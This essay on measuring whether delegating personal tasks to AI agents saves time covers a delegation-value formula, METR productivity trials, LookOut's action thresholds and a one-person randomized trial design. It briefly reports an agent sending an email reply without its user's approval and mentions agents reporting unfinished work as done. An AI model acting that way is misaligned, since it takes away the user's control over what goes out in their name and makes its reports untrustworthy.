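Each of the three profiles in *HippoCamp* has its own folder structure, taken from real users' computers. But each profile combines files from several people, and the profiles differ in content and questions as well as organisation. The researchers also accepted only volunteers with stable routines and folders or file names that an outsider could interpret, which probably excluded people with the messiest files. *Workspace-Bench 1.0* (2026) has five workspaces for different jobs, from a product manager's 1,379 files in 309 folders to a researcher's 11,020 files in 2,059 folders. A difference in scores between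 those two could be due to the jobs rather than the folders.

*FileGram* (2026) comes closest to varying only working style. It describes simulated users on six dimensions with three levels each, and every user does the same tasks. For example, one user reads files from start to finish, another searches for what they need, and a third skims widely. The styles come from a specification, though, so they may be more consistent than those of real people.

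Two experiments kept the content fixed and changed only how it was organised, but neither used personal files. In *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses*, Park, Yu and colleagues (2026) put the same documents in one folder or in a tree ten levels deep, with readable or random file names. Agents averaged 3 to 6 search steps per question with one folder and readable names, and 7 to 16 with the deep tree and random names. Few people name their files at random, so this comparison probably exaggerates the difference between real filing systems.

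In *Librarian Agents* (2026), agents answered 55.9% of questions correctly with the original folders and 57.7% with all the files in a single folder, a difference well within the margin of error, but they used about 50% more tokens to find their way around the single folder. When the researchers shuffled files into the wrong folders, accuracy fell to 51.7%. This experiment suggests that an agent might cost more to run for a piler, who keeps files together in one place, without being less accurate, and that misleading folders could do more harm than having none.

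Both experiments asked agents only to find information, so the right answer was the same in every arrangement. When an agent files a document, the correct file name and location depend on the arrangement. Testers could measure this by copying the consultant's documents into her colleague's single folder and asking an agent to file the same new receipt in both versions.

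## Measuring whether delegating was worth it

An agent that files a receipt correctly in both the consultant's folders and her colleague's may still not be worth using. If the consultant could file the receipt herself in one minute but spends four minutes explaining the job and two checking the result, she loses five minutes, which a success rate doesn't measure.

### Counting the minutes

The delegation value of a task, in minutes, is:

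V = T − I − C − pR − h − d

T is how long the person would take to do the task alone. I is the time spent instructing the agent, including answering its questions, and C is the time spent checking its work. The agent fails with probability p, and a failure takes R minutes to repair. The last two terms are the expected harm from mistakes that the check misses (h) and the privacy cost of letting the agent see the data (d). Both are hard to express in minutes, so these invented examples leave them out:

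| | Booking | Expense report, new agent | Expense report, agent that knows the routine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing it alone | 10 | 30 | 30 |
| Instructing | 2 | 12 | 3 |
| Checking | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| Chance of failure | 10% | 50% | 20% |
| Repairing a failure | 10 | 30 | 30 |
| Delegation value | saves 5 | loses 5 | saves 13 |
| Failure rate at which it breaks even | 60% | 33% | 63% |

For the booking, the sum is 10 − 2 − 2 − (0.1 × 10) = 5. The agent's running time doesn't count, because the person can usually do something else while it works.

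The expense report is a worse job to hand to a new agent than the booking, even though it takes three times as long. The consultant has to explain her file names, her account codes and which card she used, and half the time she redoes the report anyway. Even a new agent that never failed would save her only 10 minutes, because she would still spend 20 explaining and checking. An agent that knows her routine saves her more, even if it fails one time in five. Shorter instructions account for nine of the 18 minutes between the two expense columns, and fewer failures account for the other nine.

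Harm matters most when deciding how carefully to check. Suppose the eight-minute check catches 90% of failures, and each uncaught failure leads to two hours of correspondence between the consultant and the finance department. With the agent that knows her routine, she still saves about 11 minutes if she checks, but only three if she doesn't. Under these assumptions, skipping the check saves time only if the failure rate is below about 10%. She would need to know the failure rate to make that choice, and it is harder to find out when an agent reports unfinished work as done.

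Once an agent can read someone's whole mailbox, a second task exposes little more than the first, so the loss of privacy is mostly the same however many tasks the agent does. The consultant could therefore decide how many minutes a month an agent would have to save her before she would connect her email. If she says 60, and each booking saves her five minutes, an agent that only makes bookings would have to make 12 a month.

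### Tasks that rarely recur

Teaching an agent a routine takes time. If the consultant spends an hour writing down her rules and correcting practice expense reports, and then saves 13 minutes on each real one, she comes out ahead on the fifth report (5 × 13 = 65 minutes). With two trips a month, that takes about two months. Her colleague files one report a quarter, so his fifth comes a year after his first, and the company may have changed its expenses system by then. For a yearly task, the fifth run comes four years after the first.

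The agent might instead learn from ordinary use. Each report it handles before it knows the routine leaves her 18 minutes worse off than if it already knew. That adds up to 54 minutes over three reports, slightly less than the hour of set-up, and 72 minutes over four. Learning from use therefore takes less of her time than set-up only if the agent learns within three reports.

Delegating a rare task can also be worthwhile. People rarely need to reclaim the sales tax on a foreign hotel bill, but the agent can do it without learning a personal routine. Someone who has never done it might need 90 minutes, mostly to read the rules. If instructing the agent takes 10 minutes, checking its work takes 20, and 30% of attempts fail and take an hour to repair, delegating saves 42 minutes on average the first time. The main danger is that a person who doesn't know the rules may not notice a mistake.

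Tasks that are both rare and idiosyncratic are the worst candidates for delegation, and people's personal requests may include many of them. Delegating them becomes worthwhile if what the agent learns in one task also helps in others. For example, a rule that file names start with the date applies to receipts, contracts and household bills. If an hour of set-up saves 13 minutes on each of five different yearly chores, it saves 65 minutes in a year, slightly more than the set-up took. Testers could measure this by teaching an agent a routine in one task and timing the user on a different task that needs the same routine.

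### Acting before anyone asks

In those examples, the person decides whether to delegate. An agent that watches an inbox must also decide whether to start a task nobody has requested. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) bases this decision on expected utility, which weights the value of each outcome by its probability.

His example is LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that worked inside the Outlook email and calendar software. When the user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule something. It then filled in an appointment, asked whether the user wanted one, or waited. Its first estimates were based on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar.

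Let g be the probability that the user wants the service. Let a be the gain from acting, compared with waiting, when the user wants it, and b the loss from acting when the user doesn't. Acting beats waiting when ga is greater than (1 − g)b, which means that g must exceed:

g* = b ÷ (a + b)

Asking adds a third option, which usually gains less than acting when the user wants the service and loses less when the user doesn't. Some invented values, in minutes, show the effect:

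| | User wants an appointment | User doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Act | +2 | −1 |
| Ask | +1.5 | −0.25 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 |

With these values, LookOut should wait when g is below 14%, ask when it is between 14% and 60%, and act when it is above 60%. The values depend on the situation. If the user is concentrating on something else and an unwanted appointment window wastes three minutes instead of one, the threshold for acting without asking rises to about 85%. A user in a hurry loses more when the program fails to help, which lowers the thresholds. Users could also set the thresholds themselves.

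The delegation formula can supply the first number in that table. When the agent acts unprompted, the instruction time is zero, but the user still has to check the appointment and sometimes correct it. Horvitz tried to make corrections easy. If LookOut couldn't work out the date of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the most likely week and left the rest to the user, so even a wrong guess often put the user close to the right place.

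The weakness of both calculations is that somebody has to supply the numbers. Horvitz lets designers or users estimate them and doesn't report how much time LookOut actually saved. People's estimates of the time they save with AI can be badly wrong.

### Developers who misjudged their own speed

The best-known evidence comes from METR, a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), 16 programmers listed real tasks from software projects they already worked on. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and a simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on it. They completed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each.

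Before starting, the developers expected AI to shorten their tasks by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had shortened them by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed. Outside experts were further off. Economists predicted a 39% reduction and machine-learning researchers predicted 38%. The developers predicted reasonably well which tasks would take longest (the correlation between forecast and actual times was about 0.6), so they mainly misjudged the effect of the AI.

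Screen recordings show that with AI, developers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing instructions, waiting for output and reviewing it. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. They slowed down more on issues they knew well, and some reported that the AI didn't use their unwritten knowledge of their projects.

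The AI models in that trial are now very old. METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) described it as an unreliable signal of AI's current effect. METR reports that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten developers who returned from the first trial (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the 47 new ones (15% less to 9% more).

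The true savings were probably larger, because developers withheld the tasks on which AI would have helped most. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take him 20. Others refused to take part at all, though METR's cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably contributed. Developers who ran several agents at once, or did other work while an agent was running, found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

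A newer design avoids some of these problems. In the pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), everyone had the same job of making a program for training AI models run faster. The researchers randomly assigned each person a Claude model and counted only active human time, up to eight hours. People with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This design is suited to comparing two agents, but it doesn't show whether either is better than working alone. Giving everyone the same job would also leave out the details that make a task personal.

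An average can also hide large differences between people. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the second trial and estimated a speed-up of 6% overall, but 25% for the developer who gained most. The 25% is probably partly luck, because it is the highest of many estimates. Still, someone deciding whether to use an agent would want to know whether their own speed-up was closer to 6% or 25%.

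### Time saved on things that didn't need doing

A person can save time on a task without gaining much from it. In a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026 (METR, 2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but median estimates of the increase in the value of their work were between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on how the question was worded. One likely reason is that people take on extra tasks because AI has made them quick. For example, a researcher might build an interactive dashboard that the project hardly needs because it no longer takes days.

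METR (2026) found a similar problem when it estimated time savings from the logs of seven of its own technical staff. The estimates ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times on tasks done with Claude Code, a coding agent. METR treats these estimates as a soft upper limit, because someone who does a task ten times faster probably doesn't create ten times as much value.

The delegation formula needs a correction for tasks the consultant would never have done herself, because the agent hasn't saved her the time they would have taken. For these tasks, T should be the most time she would have been willing to spend to get the result. Suppose she has some missing airline miles that would take 40 minutes to claim, but she wouldn't spend more than 15 minutes to get them. If instructing the agent and checking its work take four minutes, delegating is worth at most 11 minutes to her, not 36.

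Checking can also use up much of the gain, and the person who gives the instruction isn't always the one who checks. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied records of 300 million work events at 718 companies, comparing firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Coding became more productive, but with agents, reviews took longer, contained more comments and more often led to revisions. As a result, the companies' software output didn't rise as much as coding productivity did. An agent's faulty expense claim could likewise take up more of a finance clerk's time than it saves the consultant, and the delegation formula includes only the consultant's side.

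For office work in general, Slashdot's *AI's Productivity Boost?* reports on a survey commissioned by the document-software company Foxit. Executives estimated that AI saved them about 4.6 hours a week, but that they spent about 4 hours and 20 minutes verifying the results. The 16-minute difference is far too small to take literally, because both figures are guesses. If the executives had overestimated the time saved by 10%, they would have been losing time. The survey is better evidence that checking takes long enough to be worth measuring than of any net saving.

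The percentages from programming probably don't carry over to personal tasks. Personal tasks are usually shorter than two hours, and today's agents are much better than the tools of early 2025. Software projects also have automatic tests and reviewers, while a misfiled bill will often go unnoticed by anyone but its owner. But the developers who slowed down had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and people know their own mailboxes at least as well. Someone who can file a receipt without thinking has little to gain from explaining to an agent how to do it. The gap between how much time people felt they saved and how much they measurably saved is the finding most likely to carry over, because it doesn't seem specific to code.

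### Assistants that learned from their users

Researchers tried personal assistants on people's real work long before language models. *Experience With a Learning Personal Assistant* (Mitchell, Caruana and colleagues, 1994) describes the Calendar Apprentice, a program that helped manage a meeting calendar and learned its user's preferences from how they scheduled meetings. The evidence covered about five years of use, added up across all users. One of them, a secretary, used it from June 1991 to manage a faculty member's meetings.

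The designers chose learning to reduce the set-up effort in the delegation formula, since writing separate rules for every user by hand would have taken a lot of work. Other calendar agents of the early 1990s also gave each person a private copy that learned by observing its user. LookOut continued to learn this way, and Horvitz used timings from several people to decide how long it should wait before offering help. People spent longer on long messages before they wanted the calendar, so LookOut waited longer on those messages.

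Several years of real appointments can show whether an assistant adapts when its user's habits change, for example after they start a new job. But five user-years of data from a few people can't show how well it would suit others.

Even an accurate prediction may save little time. If the secretary would have needed five seconds to enter a meeting's length, a program that suggests the right length saves her only five seconds. She reads the entry anyway, so checking the suggestion takes almost no extra time, and over 1,000 meetings she would save about 83 minutes. A modern agent that arranges a whole trip can save much more time at once, but it also gives her more to check and fix.

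### People who used agents for weeks

Several journalists described living with personal agents in autumn 2026. Their accounts are anecdotes, but they include effects that a benchmark would miss.

In *I've been using an AI agent for a month*, Bhatia (2026) describes connecting an agent called Instinct to his Gmail account and sending it requests through WhatsApp. The agent tracked flight prices, claimed missing airline points, collected insurance quotes and helped make an interactive wedding invitation that no vendor would produce within his budget. He would probably have kept putting off many of these jobs, so the time he would have needed to do them himself is a poor measure of what he gained.

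He also had a failure that would be hard to measure in minutes. Instinct sent a reply to a company's press representative without his approval while he was still working on it. No harm came of it, but he then told the agent always to ask first, so he now has the extra work of approving every message. He was also uneasy to learn that disconnecting Gmail doesn't delete the emails the agent has already stored, which means he can't recover the formula's privacy cost by stopping.

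In *How I'm Using AI Agents*, Caplan (2026) describes testing 12 agents. OpenAI's Dots collected a batch of related emails into a document, which he thought would have taken him 45 minutes. That estimate doesn't include the time he spent giving instructions and checking the result. Dots also flagged an appointment missing from his calendar, and another agent reminded him about an important email he had forgotten to send. He couldn't have listed those tasks beforehand because he didn't know they needed doing. A user could separately count useful and useless alerts, and estimate what each useful one prevented.

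Caplan also reports that Dots required a plan starting at $100 a month. For someone who values an hour at $30, Dots would have to save 200 minutes a month to cover that price, or five minutes on each of 40 bookings. In Tom's Guide's *I used Meta Muse as an AI house manager*, a mother of three writes that handing over administrative tasks kept her household more organised than ever. That could be well worth paying for even if it saved her no time.

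None of these writers did similar tasks without an agent for comparison. They also review technology for a living, so they have less reason to write about a month in which an agent did nothing remarkable. Their stories are useful for deciding what to record in a trial, such as unapproved actions, but they can't show how much time a typical user would save.

### A trial for one person

The consultant could find out for herself by adapting METR's method. She would choose at random which of her own tasks to do with the agent and which to do without it.

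1. She lists real tasks she expects to do in the coming weeks, and writes down how long each would take her alone and what a good result would be.
2. She puts similar tasks into pairs, such as the expense claims for two short trips.
3. A coin flip decides which task in each pair goes to the agent. She does the other one herself at around the same time.
4. She logs all her active time, including instructions, answers to questions, checking and repairs. If finance returns a claim three weeks later, she adds the time it takes to fix it.
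5. She compares the total times within each pair.

She has to write the list before she flips the coin. Otherwise she might unconsciously choose easy tasks for the agent or, like some of METR's developers, leave out tasks she doesn't want to do herself. If the agent fails at a task and she finishes it by hand, she should keep it in the agent's column, because the time she spends finishing it is part of the time delegating takes. She should record set-up time separately so that she can divide it by the number of times she expects to repeat the task.

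Her forecasts help correct for the chance that the coin flips put harder tasks in one group. In METR's first trial, the tasks on which developers could use AI took 34% longer in the raw figures. Judging by the developers' own forecasts, those tasks were also slightly harder to begin with, and adjusting for this reduced the figure to 19%.

The comparison should cover quality as well as time, since an agent could save 20 minutes by doing a worse job. The consultant could ask her colleague to shuffle the claims and remove anything that identifies who prepared each one. A week later, she should mark them herself, because only she knows whether a claim follows her habits. She can't judge some tasks blind, such as tidying her inbox, because she will know whether she did them herself.

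Epoch AI's staff ran a similar test on their own work, but did not compare the time it took with working alone. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) collected tasks that Epoch does regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judged AI by the standards they expect of people. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the highest average score, at 65%. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a later round in which none of six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met the standard for an employee. Such work could still have positive delegation value if correcting it takes less time than starting from nothing, so a personal trial needs to record repair time as well as a mark.

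### How many tasks it takes

Suppose the agent really saves four minutes per task, and the differences within pairs have a standard deviation of 10 minutes. The average of n pairs then has a standard error of 10 ÷ √n. For a result to be significant at the 5% level, the average has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For the trial to detect the saving 80% of the time, the true saving has to be another 0.84 standard errors beyond that, or 2.8 in all. So:

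n = (2.8 × 10 ÷ 4)² = 49 pairs

That is 98 tasks, or nearly six months at four a week. To detect a saving half as large, she would need four times as many pairs.

Occasional failures make the times more variable. With the new agent from the first table, half of the expense reports need 30 extra minutes, which by itself gives a standard deviation of 15 minutes. If everything else contributes 10 minutes, the total is about 18, and she would need around 100 pairs to detect the five-minute loss. With an agent that knows her routine, she would detect the 13-minute saving after about a dozen pairs. One person can detect large effects on a frequent task, but would struggle to measure small effects, or any effect on a task she does twice a year.

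A short trial can still be useful if she doesn't demand statistical significance. After ten pairs with a standard deviation of 10 minutes, the 95% confidence interval extends about seven minutes either side of the average. An average loss of 12 minutes would be a good reason to stop delegating that task, but she could conclude very little from an average saving of two minutes. Several people could also run the same trial and combine their results to better estimate the average saving and get some idea of how much it varies between people.

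### Objections to the trial

While the agent is new, the consultant may spend time trying things out or checking every detail, so her early times could make it look worse than it will later be. They could also make it look better if enthusiasm makes her work faster. She could decide beforehand to exclude the first two weeks, or compare early pairs with late ones. Practice doesn't always help as much as people expect. In METR's first trial, Becker and colleagues saw no clear improvement over developers' first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor, the main AI coding tool in the trial.

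The model behind an agent may be replaced during a six-month trial. The estimate for METR's original developers moved from 19% slower to 18% faster between two trials that began six months apart, although fewer of them took part in the second and the choice of tasks was probably biased. Pairing tasks done around the same time keeps the comparison fair when the model changes, because the consultant's own speed is measured in the same week. The overall average will still mix several versions of the agent. If she only wants to know whether to keep using it, she should record the version and give more weight to recent pairs.

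Some minutes are also more pleasant than others. Someone who likes choosing restaurants loses something by handing that to an agent, however fast it is, while someone who dreads phoning an insurer might gladly spend 20 minutes instructing an agent to avoid a 10-minute call. Some of METR's developers found their work took less effort with AI, which might be a good reason to use it even when it slowed them down. One compared working without it to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. The consultant could leave out tasks she enjoys and weight her time on the others by how much she dislikes them. If a minute on the phone is as bad to her as three minutes of typing, then avoiding a 10-minute call is worth 30 minutes of typing. She should choose the weights before she sees the results.

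Lost skill is the hardest downside of delegating to measure. After a year of delegating her expenses, the consultant may have forgotten the account codes, and so take longer to check a claim and miss more mistakes. A trial in which she still does half the tasks herself would underestimate this loss because it keeps her in practice. After the trial, she could time herself doing an occasional claim by hand, or have her colleague put an error into a draft to see whether she finds it. If she gets slower or starts missing errors, she will need to count that against delegating. When she has no other use for a skill, getting slower at it matters only if she may have to take the task back, for instance because the agent's price rises or the service closes.
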